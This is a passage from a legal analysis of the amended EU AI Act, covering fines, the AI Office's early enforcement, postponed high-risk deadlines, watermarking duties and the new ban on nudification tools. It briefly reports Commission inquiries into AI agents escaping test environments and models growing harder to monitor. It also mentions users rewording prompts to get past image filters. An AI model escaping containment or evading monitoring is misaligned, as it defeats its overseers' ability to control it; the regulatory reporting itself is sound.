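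| Maximum fine | EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices; EUR 15 million or 3% for other breaches; EUR 7.5 million or 1% for false information | EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No |

The lack of an inspection power is a weakness in model cases. If a provider withholds an internal safety test, the Commission can fine it but cannot search its offices for the document. The product powers may partly fill this gap when the same company makes both the model and the product. The Office can use information from a product case only "for the purpose of this Regulation", meaning the AI Act, which includes the duties on models. If officials inspecting the Canadian developer's chatbot found evidence that the developer had ignored a systemic risk, the Office could probably use it in a model case. It could not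 inspect the chatbot as a pretext for investigating the model, because it has to state the subject and purpose of each inspection.

### Fines for a company with EUR 10 billion turnover

For large companies, the higher of the two figures in each ceiling applies. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms this for banned practices. At a turnover of EUR 10 billion, the percentage always gives the higher figure. The Canadian developer would face these maximum amounts:

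| Breach | Product | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | 7%: EUR 700 million | No separate ceiling, as the bans concern AI systems |
| Other duty under the Act | 3%: EUR 300 million | 3%: EUR 300 million |
| Refusal to answer a compulsory request | 3%: EUR 300 million | 3%: EUR 300 million |
| False or misleading answer | 1%: EUR 100 million | 3%: EUR 300 million |
| Each day of delay after a periodic penalty decision | About EUR 1.4 million | None |

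The daily figure is 5% of the developer's average daily turnover of about EUR 27.4 million (EUR 10 billion divided by 365). The law refers to 5% of "the average daily income or worldwide annual turnover" per day. Read literally, 5% of annual turnover would allow EUR 500 million a day, which can hardly be what the legislators meant. The Digital Services Act has the same wording.

The Commission's implementing regulation also mentions periodic penalty payments in its rules on time limits for models. But Article 101 provides only for fines, and a rule about time limits cannot create a new penalty. A model provider that ignores an order therefore risks another fine but does not owe a penalty that accumulates daily.

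For products, a developer that refuses to answer a compulsory request from the AI Office risks three times the fine it would risk for a misleading reply, so a company with something to hide might prefer to mislead the Office. For models, the maximum fine is the same for both, which makes more sense.

When the Office supervises a product, Article 75c lets it fine breaches of any provision of the Act, up to the 3% ceiling that Article 99(4) applies only to listed duties. These provisions include the duty to support AI literacy among staff, which is not on that list. If a national authority supervises the product, national law sets the penalty for breaching that duty.

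To fine a model provider, the Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, whereas for products, intent and negligence affect only the size of the fine. The requirement will seldom protect a large developer, since a company with lawyers and a compliance department will struggle to show that it was not negligent.

These are maximums, and actual fines must be proportionate. If a developer breached its duties for both its model and its chatbot, the Commission could in principle impose two fines, but it could not punish the same conduct twice.

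### The first requests to model providers

The Commission sent its first requests for information to model providers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because 29 August was a Saturday.

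Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers and covered security, independent evaluations and how they monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office.

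According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In a product case, a company would not have to answer a request with that title. Article 91 has no such voluntary procedure, so a model provider should not take the title to mean that it can ignore the questions.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are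 becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

These questions suggest that the Commission takes a broad view of incident reporting. According to ECO, OpenAI and Anthropic must report such incidents to the Office, and Virkkunen said they had done so. This does not settle whether a break-in during testing meets the Act's definition of a serious incident, but a provider now takes a greater risk by not reporting one.

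Virkkunen also said the Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not explicitly require outside testers. The code of practice adds commitments on independent evaluation, but a company that has not signed it could argue that its own testers are good enough.

By early December, the Commission appeared to have used only its power to request information, although Virkkunen said in November that it could also open investigations. According to Uuk, The Future Society and other organisations urged EU leaders in an open letter to ensure that the Commission also used evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, and it is normal to start by asking questions. But the signatories also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers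 declare about themselves. More requests for information will not solve that problem unless the Office can check the answers.

When the ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December, the Commission sent information requests to Apple, Google and Meta about such apps on their services. According to The Brussels Times, it sent them under the Digital Services Act, so it did not need the new product powers in Article 75a.

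### Staff for both tasks

The European Commission estimated that it would need 53 full-time posts for product supervision and an EU-level regulatory sandbox. It planned to fill 15 of them by redeploying staff, including five officials and about five contract staff with legal and procedural expertise. The other 38 would be new. A footnote in the budget plan lists 48 additional posts, apparently because it also counts ten of the redeployed posts.

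All 38 new posts were for external staff, mainly on contracts. These posts fit poorly with the legislators' later request for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Commission planned to spend EUR 4.1 million in 2026 and EUR 7.7 million in 2027, with most of the money reallocated within the EU's Digital Europe programme.

The estimate shows what the Commission planned in November 2025, not how many people the Office employed in late 2026. It is also out of date because the legislators later removed some products from the Office's supervision, added others from companies in the same group, and gave pre-market testing to notified bodies. The Commission would probably need fewer testers than it expected, but it is harder to say whether it would need fewer investigators.

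The new Article 64(3) requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the Act. The European Parliament and Council of the EU made this subject to the annual budget procedure and did not specify a number of posts or reserve any staff for models.

Product work could draw staff away from systemic-risk supervision. The Commission wrote that the AI Office's staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the Act, so moving anyone to product work takes them off other work. Lawyers like those it planned to move would also prepare a fining case against a model provider. Technical staff could also be needed for both, since someone who can test a chatbot for dangerous answers can often test the underlying model too.

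Deadlines make this more likely. The Office must answer a national authority's request about a product within four months, and anyone can complain about a product. It has no comparable deadline for evaluating a model after the scientific panel issues an alert. A manager with too few staff will tend to do the work with a legal deadline first, even if the other work addresses a greater risk.

There are also reasons to expect less competition. Most high-risk duties begin only in December 2027 or later, so the Office has time to recruit. It can also borrow national experts and recover the full cost of supervision from companies that break the rules. The European Commission expected product and model evaluations to support each other, which is plausible when one company makes both the product and the model. That benefit is smaller for platforms' own ranking algorithms.

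So far there is little sign that products are diverting the Office from models, since its first known requests under the Act concerned models. The greater risk will come in December 2027, when the Office has to supervise recruitment, credit and education tools as well. The Commission's two performance indicators would not reveal a problem, because they count the products under supervision and the companies applying to the sandbox. It would be more useful to track the number of model evaluations completed each year and the time from a scientific panel alert to a decision.

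## The postponed high-risk deadlines beside the model timetable

The high-risk duties for recruitment, credit and education tools begin on 2 December 2027. In the Commission's proposal, this was the latest possible date, and the duties could have begun earlier once the Commission had decided that companies had what they needed to comply.

### The Commission's conditional start

Under the 2024 Act, the duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, a year later. The standards were already late by June 2025, when Table.Media (2025) reported in *AI Act: A 'stop the clock' approach becomes increasingly likely* that the Commission would probably give businesses more time.

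Five months later the European Commission proposed to tie the start of the duties to its own decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The Annex III duties would begin six months after that decision and the Annex I duties twelve months after. If the Commission decided late or never, the duties would begin anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

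| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III duties begin | Annex I duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | 1 August 2027 | 1 February 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 October 2027, or never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Adopted law (no decision needed) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The proposal did not define "adequate". According to its recital 22, the measures could include harmonised standards, Commission guidelines and common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing. The Commission could therefore have argued that its own guidelines were enough, or waited for every standard. The proposal also set no deadline for the Commission's decision.

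A company selling recruitment software might have had only six months' notice. It might also have gone to court to argue that the measures were inadequate, which would have left its competitors unsure whether the date would change.

### Why the legislators fixed the dates

The law firm Cooley (2026) writes that industry and member states had raised serious concerns about the pace of implementation. Some in industry, including the German association KIBV, supported the conditional start.

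The Council and Parliament accepted the delay but replaced the condition with fixed dates. Mondaq lists these dates among the points on which the two institutions already agreed when negotiations began. Recital 40 of the adopted law mentions two aims, legal certainty and avoiding further delays.

As the table shows, the fixed dates never bring the duties forward compared with the conditional ones, because the legislators took the latest dates in the Commission's proposal and made them the only dates. Companies gained a date they could plan for, but people screened by recruitment software lost the chance of protection from mid-2027 or earlier. That loss was smaller if the standards were going to be late anyway.

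A fixed date also doesn't guarantee that the standards will be ready. The legislators wrote in recital 40 that the Commission "should ensure" that supporting measures are in place in time, but it faces no penalty if it fails. They did set deadlines for some guidance. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how companies can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product-safety law. Its guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027, only three months before the first duties begin.

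August 2026 was also a fixed date, and the legislators moved it a few days before it arrived. A company might reasonably suspect that they would postpone the deadline again if the standards were still missing in late 2027. But stopping its preparations would be a considerable risk, because another postponement would need a new law.

### Whether the reasons for delay stop at the models

Model providers already had duties, a code of practice and a supervisor, which are good reasons not to change their timetable. But the distinction between models and systems is less clear than it seems.

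The legislators relaxed companies' duty to ensure the AI literacy of their staff, even though it had applied since February 2025. They could have relaxed the model duties too if they had wanted to.

The argument about standards is also weaker than it appears. Model providers relied on a code of practice in place of a harmonised standard, and the Commission could have supplied substitutes for the high-risk rules too. Its proposal listed late common specifications and guidance, both of which were the Commission's responsibility, among the causes of the problem. The timetables for models and systems therefore differed partly because the Commission finished the substitute for models first. In the Commission's defence, a code for a few dozen model developers is easier to agree than technical rules for products as different as exam software and medical devices.

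The lack of national authorities is no reason to delay the duties for products that the AI Office supervises. If the Canadian developer from the earlier examples sells its own recruitment tool, it does not have to wait for a national authority and does not need an outside testing body. The missing standards and guidance are the only part of the official justification that applies to this tool, but its deadline was still postponed by the full sixteen months.

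The legislators could have set an earlier date for products supervised by the AI Office. But the rules would then have applied to two competing recruitment tools from different dates depending on who made the underlying model, which would have been hard to defend. A common date is simpler, though it gives some companies more time than the official reasons justify.

### A timeline for one recruitment tool

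Suppose an outside firm builds a recruitment tool on the Canadian developer's model, which has systemic risk and came out in October 2026. The firm starts selling the tool to private employers on 1 March 2027.

| Date | Under the 2024 Act | Under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on model providers begin | Same |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce the model duties; high-risk duties for recruitment tools begin | Commission can enforce the model duties |
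| 15 October 2026 | Developer releases the model and must comply | Same |
| 1 March 2027 | Firm must meet the high-risk requirements before it sells the tool | Firm can sell the tool without meeting them |
| 2 December 2027 | No change | High-risk duties begin for new tools and for older ones whose design changes significantly |

The recruitment tool's high-risk duties now start 28 months after the model duties instead of 12. For AI in Annex I products, the high-risk duties start 36 months after the model duties instead of 24.

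For this firm, the change is greater than a sixteen-month delay. Under the 2024 Act, it would have had to check its data, document the tool and make human oversight possible before the first sale. Under the amended Act, it can sell the tool for nine months without these duties, and it may never have to meet them if it leaves the design unchanged after that.

### What protects job applicants in the meantime

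The developer's duties under Article 55 offer an individual applicant little help because they concern risks at EU level, such as large-scale cyberattacks. If the tool ranks women lower because the firm tuned it on an employer's past hiring decisions, the problem arises after the developer has delivered its model. Other laws provide some of the missing protection.

| Risk | Law that already applies | Duty still to come |
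|---|---|---|
| The tool puts women or older people at a disadvantage | EU equality law, which binds the employer | Firm must examine its data for bias |
| The software rejects someone without human involvement | Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Firm must design the tool so that people can oversee it |
| An applicant does not realise that the interviewer is a chatbot | Article 50 of the AI Act | Employer must say that it uses a high-risk system to assess applicants |
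| The tool infers employees' emotions from video | Ban in Article 5 of the AI Act | None needed, apart from narrow exceptions to the ban |
| The rankings are inaccurate or change at random | Mainly the contract between firm and employer | Firm must ensure accuracy, robustness and logging |

Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. An employer can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply because a recruiter read the ranking and made the decision. The Court of Justice weakened this defence in 2023 when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An applicant could make the same argument about a ranking, but would probably have to go to court to find out whether it succeeds.

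Equality law applies to hiring whether a person or a program screens applicants, but discrimination is difficult to prove. A rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, and until the logging duty begins, there may be no records that would show a pattern. Equality law gives people a remedy after discrimination has happened, whereas the high-risk rules require the tool's provider to look for bias before selling it.

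Applicants might also try to use Article 86 of the AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system listed in Annex III contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The legislators did not postpone this article, but they did postpone Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. An employer could therefore argue that its tool is not yet legally high-risk. The argument is probably correct, although the legislators could have avoided the doubt by giving both articles the same date.

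*Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the omnibus package would also amend the GDPR, so the protection under that law could change before December 2027.

### Information along the supply chain

Both timetables affect the firm that makes the recruitment tool. The Canadian developer already has to explain its model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it. The firm can use this information to prepare, but it does not yet have to produce its own risk assessment or technical documentation.

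Getting the model information first helps the firm, which needs to understand the model before it can assess the tool. Under the 2024 Act, the firm would have had a year between the two steps, and now it has 28 months. It can also compare several models before choosing one.

It may be late 2027 before anyone asks for the right information. Annex XII requires a general description of the model, including how it interacts with other software and what data went into its training. It does not require the developer to test how the model ranks CVs from people of different ages. A firm with its own duties would have reason to demand such tests or run them. Without those duties, it may accept the standard documentation, and the developer will have no reason to offer more.

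Article 25 of the Act will give the firm more leverage. Under Article 25(4), the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. Under Article 25(2), the original provider of a system must cooperate with any company that changes the system so much that it becomes the new provider. The omnibus introduced fines of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of either paragraph. But it also postponed Article 25, so for a recruitment tool these fines cannot apply before December 2027.

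The delay is particularly awkward for firms that build on open-source models. In *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, an interview study from October 2025, companies working on high-risk systems reported difficulty getting compliance information, particularly about open-source models. Article 53 does little to help them because of its open-source exemption. Article 25(4) has a similar exemption, but that exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. From December 2027, the provider of an open model may therefore have to give a recruitment firm information that it does not have to provide today. It is unclear how a written agreement would work for a model that anyone can download without contacting the provider.

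Model developers can expect such requests before December 2027. A careful customer will want help now, because redesigning a tool that turns out to be biased may take many months. The developer can refuse to provide more than Annex XII requires, but it may lose the customer to a competitor that agrees.

### The exemption for systems already on the market

Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2024 Act already included this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. By postponing the duties, the legislators also moved the cut-off, so any recruitment tool launched in the extra sixteen months can also qualify for the exemption.

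The exemption covers a whole product line. According to recital 39, the provider only needs to have lawfully sold or put into service one unit of the same "type and model" before the cut-off. ("Model" here means a version of a product, not a general-purpose AI model.) A firm that sells its first licence for a tool on 1 December 2027 can still sell that tool unchanged in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

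For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. This date was already in the 2024 Act, in a paragraph about older systems, although Cooley presents it as a new deadline that replaces the one in August 2026. A supplier that first sells a recruitment tool to a city council in 2028 should therefore assume that it has to comply from the first day.

Much depends on what counts as a significant change. Suppose the Canadian developer withdraws its model in 2029 and the firm has to move its tool to a newer one. Even if the firm kept the same interface and selection criteria, it would be hard to call the change insignificant, because the model ranks the applicants and a new one may rank the same applicants differently.

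A recital of the 2024 Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider foresaw in its first conformity assessment. An exempt tool never had such an assessment, so the definition does not fit it well. The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification, and it would be useful for them to cover replacing an underlying model.

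If replacing the underlying model ends the exemption, many products built on general-purpose models will lose it soon, because model developers regularly retire old versions. The exemption will last longest for self-contained software that its maker rarely updates. This is odd, because old, unmaintained software is not obviously safer.

The rules for older general-purpose models are stricter, because the extra time for these models ends on 2 August 2027 whether or not the provider changes them. The legislators therefore had an example of an expiring exemption in the same article.

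### The criticism that people are left unprotected

In the wider debate, industry called the EU's simplification drive too slow and digital-rights groups said it went too far, according to Stan (2026) in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*.

Critics object to how the delay combines with Article 111(2). In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the 2024 Act, gave the example of a hiring system. She warned that if it launched before 2 December 2027, it could remain outside the Act indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and argued that it encourages companies to launch the riskier systems early, because those have the most duties to avoid. Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory also expected some companies to rush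 products to market.

Under the 2024 Act, the provider of a tool launched in the extra sixteen months would have had to meet the substantive requirements from the first sale, but now it may never have to. The Commission expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because those requirements stayed the same, which is wrong for such tools.

A better reply is that if the duties had begun in August 2026 without standards or authorities, many companies would have produced paperwork that nobody could properly check. Careful companies would have spent money on methods that the standards might later contradict, and careless ones would have run little risk of a penalty. A rush to market also has commercial limits, because a firm that wants to keep its exemption cannot significantly improve its product, and large employers may refuse to buy a tool that would fail the legal requirements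 for newer ones.

This reply supports a delay but not a permanent exemption. The legislators could have postponed the duties to December 2027 and kept the cut-off at 2 August 2026. Companies would have had the same time to prepare, and tools launched in between would have had to comply once the duties began. That would have removed most of the incentive Lagodinsky described. Some firms that sold a tool in good faith before the standards existed would have had to rebuild it, but they would have known the deadline when they launched.

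Soares also reports criticism of how the Commission prepared the proposal. According to Vranken, one consultation had only 11 or 12 participants, all but one from industry. An analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures measure access to the Commission and don't establish that industry got what it wanted. The legislators rejected the conditional start that some in industry had supported.

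### The criticism that the delay repairs nothing

Other critics think the high-risk rules were a mistake and that the legislators should have used the omnibus to change them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and writes that Brussels only bought itself time. (She counts seventeen months of delay for Annex III systems, but it is sixteen.)

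Grimm, in *Let Europeans use AI*, gives the example of a maths teacher who builds a tool that sets pupils a weekly quiz and then generates homework at each pupil's level. Grimm made a version in 20 minutes. Because the tool evaluates learning outcomes and uses them to steer learning, it falls under Annex III, and the teacher would have to work through the high-risk rules before using it in 2028. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes an American entrepreneur who would not bring a similar product to Europe because he believed it would soon be illegal.

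The entrepreneur was mistaken about the law, since a high-risk system is legal if it meets the requirements. Raposo's description is also too harsh for some sectors. The omnibus moved machinery out of most of the Act and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so some products are no longer high-risk. Smaller companies can use simpler documentation. The companies in the October 2025 interview study were broadly positive about the Act as a common European framework, so not all businesses consider it unworkable.

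For recruitment and education tools, however, Raposo is largely right. The legislators left these categories in Annex III unchanged and made few changes to the requirements, so a firm that found the requirements excessive in 2026 will find them almost as excessive in December 2027. They seem reasonable for software that screens thousands of applicants, because a hidden bias could shut many people out of jobs. They are much harder to defend for a teacher's homemade quiz, which is in the same legal category as a commercial exam system.

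The Act has an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task. The exemption probably does not help the teacher, because it never covers systems that profile individuals, and the tool assesses each pupil's performance. But the Commission can remove a use from Annex III by delegated act if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It can also add new conditions under which systems qualify for the exemption, if there is reliable evidence that those systems are harmless. It could use either power before December 2027 without waiting for another omnibus.

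## Smaller changes that reach model developers

Text and image generators already on the market had to mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026, while companies selling recruitment tools gained time until December 2027. New bans on tools for sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material also began to apply on 2 December 2026. The marking rule and the bans apply to AI systems, but they affect model developers, who often sell generators themselves and supply the models in other companies' products.

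The omnibus also lets model developers use sensitive personal data to look for bias and gives some relief to mid-sized companies. A separate proposal on data law would change which personal data developers can use for training.

### Marking generated content

Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Providers can choose the method, according to Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026). They might add metadata that records a file's origin, or hide a watermark in the content. People looking at a picture will not normally notice either. Deployers have a separate duty to label deepfakes visibly, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

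Providers do not have to mark output from tools that only assist with standard editing, such as spelling correction, or that do not substantially alter the user's input. Geekweek reports that the Commission also exempts source code, communication purely between IT systems and some industrial uses. The Canadian developer would therefore have to mark an essay written by its chatbot, but not a computer program.

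The 2024 Act would have applied this duty to every generator from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market before that date until 2 February 2027, and Parliament wanted 2 November 2026. The legislators settled on a deadline of 2 December 2026. Generators launched on or after 2 August had to comply from the start.

A short delay was reasonable because the related code of practice came late. The final Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which is separate from the code for models, appeared on 10 June 2026, according to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The delay gave providers almost six months to apply it instead of less than eight weeks. There was less reason to wait until February, since several large developers were already adding watermarks or metadata to images.

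The code is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have found it adequate. The proposal would have allowed the Commission to assess codes of this kind. The adopted Article 50(7) requires it to do so, and extends the assessment to the deployers' labels. As with the code for models, the Commission can set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

One of the code's most useful provisions exempts signatories from watermarking texts shorter than 200 tokens. Article 50(2) of the Act has no exception for short texts. The code's threshold makes sense because watermarks are hard to detect reliably in short texts. One common method divides the vocabulary at random into two halves and makes the model favour one of them. In ordinary text, about 50% of the tokens come from the favoured half, and in watermarked text the share might be 60%. A detector that flags texts at 60% or more would wrongly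 flag about one in five human-written texts of 25 tokens, but fewer than one in 300 texts of 200 tokens. A provider that hasn't signed the code could use the same calculation to argue that marking very short texts is not technically feasible, but it would have to make that case itself.

Since 2 December, providers have had to mark the output of every generator on the EU market, regardless of when it was launched. They do not have to mark content generated before 2 August, and older systems could lawfully produce unmarked content for four months after that date. A missing mark is therefore poor evidence that a person made something.

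A firm that builds a generator on someone else's model and sells it under its own name is responsible for marking its output. It may still need the model developer's help, because the usual way to watermark text is to influence which words the model generates. A firm with only API access cannot do this unless the developer offers it. Model developers that sell no products of their own can therefore expect customers to ask for watermarking.

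Supervision and fines follow the general rules for products. In Ireland, 15 authorities share supervision of AI systems. The media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, covers Article 50 for broadcasters and several kinds of online service.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

A machine-readable mark does little for someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. When the bans took effect, Virkkunen said that neither transparency about such content nor removing it afterwards was enough, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

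OKdiario's *El día 2 la UE prohíbe las apps que desnudan con IA* (2026) traces the ban to a Spanish proposal made after the Grok scandal and says that Parliament added it to the reform. It omits that the Council's mandate already contained such a ban before Parliament's committees voted.

The European Union's amending regulation adds two prohibited practices to Article 5. Point (ba) covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. It does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible depictions, or edits that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

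An app that exists to undress people in photographs is an easy case, because that is its intended purpose. General-purpose image generators are harder, since almost any capable one could produce such pictures. For these, Article 5(1a) bans placing the system on the market or putting it into service only if two conditions are met:

- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or functions, without significant technical modification.
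- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Suppose the Canadian developer sells an image generator that lets users upload a photograph and describe the changes they want. It is foreseeable that some will upload a picture of a colleague and ask for a nude version. If testers can get such an image repeatedly, the outcome is also reproducible, though a single freak result probably would not be. Rewording the request to get past a filter is hardly a significant technical modification, but retraining the model on pornography probably is.

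The generator then stays legal only if its safeguards are good enough. Examples in Recital 12 include removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abuse. The recital also mentions usage restrictions, but William Fry doubts that a provider could rely on contract terms alone. The developer should keep records of its tests, because it may have to show that the safeguards work.

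The rules are less clear about how often safeguards may fail. Article 5(1a) requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. Only the article is binding, but a standard of zero failures would make most capable image generators illegal, and the legislators wrote that they did not want to stop providers from developing the technical capability. A developer that blocks nearly all attempts and quickly closes the gaps it learns about should comply, but one that leaves a known way around its safeguards open for months probably does not.

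Safeguards against child abuse material are difficult to test because generating the material can be a crime, even to check a filter. Recital 13 says the ban should not prevent legitimate safety testing where national law recognises a defence. The developer therefore has to check the criminal law of each country where its testers work, and may have to rely partly on indirect tests, such as whether the model refuses requests and whether its training data was free of such material.

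The bans apply to deployers only if they intentionally use a system to make the prohibited material, so a company whose staff produce such an image by accident does not breach them. The Act's rules for deployers do not cover private individuals acting for purely personal reasons, though national criminal law may still apply.

Both new points refer to placing on the market, putting into service or using "an AI system". If the Canadian developer only licenses its image model, the firm that builds an app on it has to pass the safeguards test and risks the fine. The developer's training choices still matter, because training and architecture are among the factors that make an outcome foreseeable. If the developer runs its own website where people can generate images, it also provides a system and has to pass the test itself.

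One practical reason to apply the ban to systems and not to models is that many of the safeguards in recital 12, such as request filters and reporting tools, belong to the product rather than the trained network. But this leaves a gap for open models. A developer could publish the weights of an image model with no safeguards, and a private person could run it at home to make deepfakes of a neighbour. If the weights alone are not a system, the ban covers neither the developer nor the user. The ban is more likely to cover the developer if it also publishes ready-made software for generating images, since a regulator could treat the weights and software together as a system.

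The exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover Article 5, so companies that already offered such tools had to withdraw or adapt them by 2 December. The bans took effect that day, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Victims can complain to an authority or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. It would help if the Commission specified in the final version how much retraining counts as a significant modification and when published weights become a system.

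### Using sensitive data to find bias

A developer may need data on people's ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups differently. The GDPR generally prohibits the use of such data, along with data on health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive subjects. Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends the exception to deployers of these systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

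For model providers, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A tendency to give worse medical answers about patients with darker skin would qualify. The article permits providers to look for bias but does not require them to.

They also have to meet six conditions. They must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
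- limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example through pseudonyms
- restrict and document access
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends
- record why they needed it

The 2024 Act allowed such processing only where "strictly necessary". The European Commission proposed "necessary" for high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for the rest, but the legislators restored "strictly necessary" in both cases. The choice of wording matters less than it might seem, because the first condition already rules out sensitive data if other data would be good enough. The wording has more effect on how much data a developer can use.

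For example, the developer may suspect that its model misjudges 13% of cases for one group and 10% for another. By a standard rule of thumb, it needs about 1,800 cases from each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. If the developer holds 500,000 health records, it could perhaps argue that using them all is "necessary" for a more precise estimate, but it would be much harder to argue that this is "strictly necessary" when a few thousand would be enough to test for the difference.

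The condition on other parties could cause problems along the supply chain. If the recruitment firm finds that the underlying model ranks applicants from one ethnic group lower, it cannot use Article 4a to send the applicants' data to the model developer. It can describe the problem or send synthetic examples, but the developer may need to find its own data to reproduce the fault. The condition also makes it difficult to give an outside auditor access to the data. It protects applicants from having their data passed between companies, but makes some biases harder to fix.

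Moving the exception out of Article 10 also made it available sooner. Article 10 is among the high-risk rules that the legislators postponed, so without the move, providers of recruitment tools could not have relied on the exception before December 2027. They can now use it to find biases before their duties under those rules begin.

### Relief for small mid-caps

The omnibus gives small mid-caps several advantages that the Act had reserved for smaller firms. Under the EU definition, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to EUR 150 million or a balance sheet of up to EUR 129 million. These companies can now use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. They also get priority access to the AI Office's sandbox and lower ceilings on some fines.

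Money from investors does not count as turnover. An AI developer with 500 employees, billions in funding and sales of EUR 100 million could therefore be a small mid-cap, unless a larger company controls it.

As in the Council's drafts, the lower ceilings apply only to products. Article 101 has none for models, even for small firms. For the earlier example of a small mid-cap with a turnover of EUR 100 million, the maximum fines are:

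| Breach | 2024 Act | Proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | EUR 35 million | EUR 7 million | EUR 35 million |
| Most other duties for products, including marking | EUR 15 million | EUR 3 million | EUR 3 million |
| False information about a product | EUR 7.5 million | EUR 1 million | EUR 1 million |
| Duties on models | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million | EUR 15 million |

The legislators rejected the European Commission's proposal to lower the ceiling on fines for banned practices. But small and medium-sized enterprises still have a lower ceiling for all three kinds of product breach. A firm with a turnover of EUR 2 million faces a fine of at most 7% of turnover, or EUR 140,000, for a nudification app. Since such apps can come from very small firms, the threat of losing market access may matter more than the fine.

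For models, the fixed amount of EUR 15 million exceeds 3% of turnover for any developer with turnover below EUR 500 million. For the company in the table, it is 15% of turnover, five times the share that a very large developer risks. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to impose the maximum for a late training summary. But a mid-sized developer cannot assume that its new status protects it, and if money for compliance is short, its model documentation should come before most of its product paperwork.

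A single ceiling makes sense for models with systemic risk, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company. It is harder to justify for the basic duties in Article 53, which also apply to modest models. The legislators could have lowered the ceiling for those duties alone, but they would have had to reopen the rules on models.

### The separate proposal on training data

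Article 4a does not give developers general permission to train models on sensitive data. The other proposal in the Commission's Digital Omnibus package would go further by amending the GDPR in two places that affect training.

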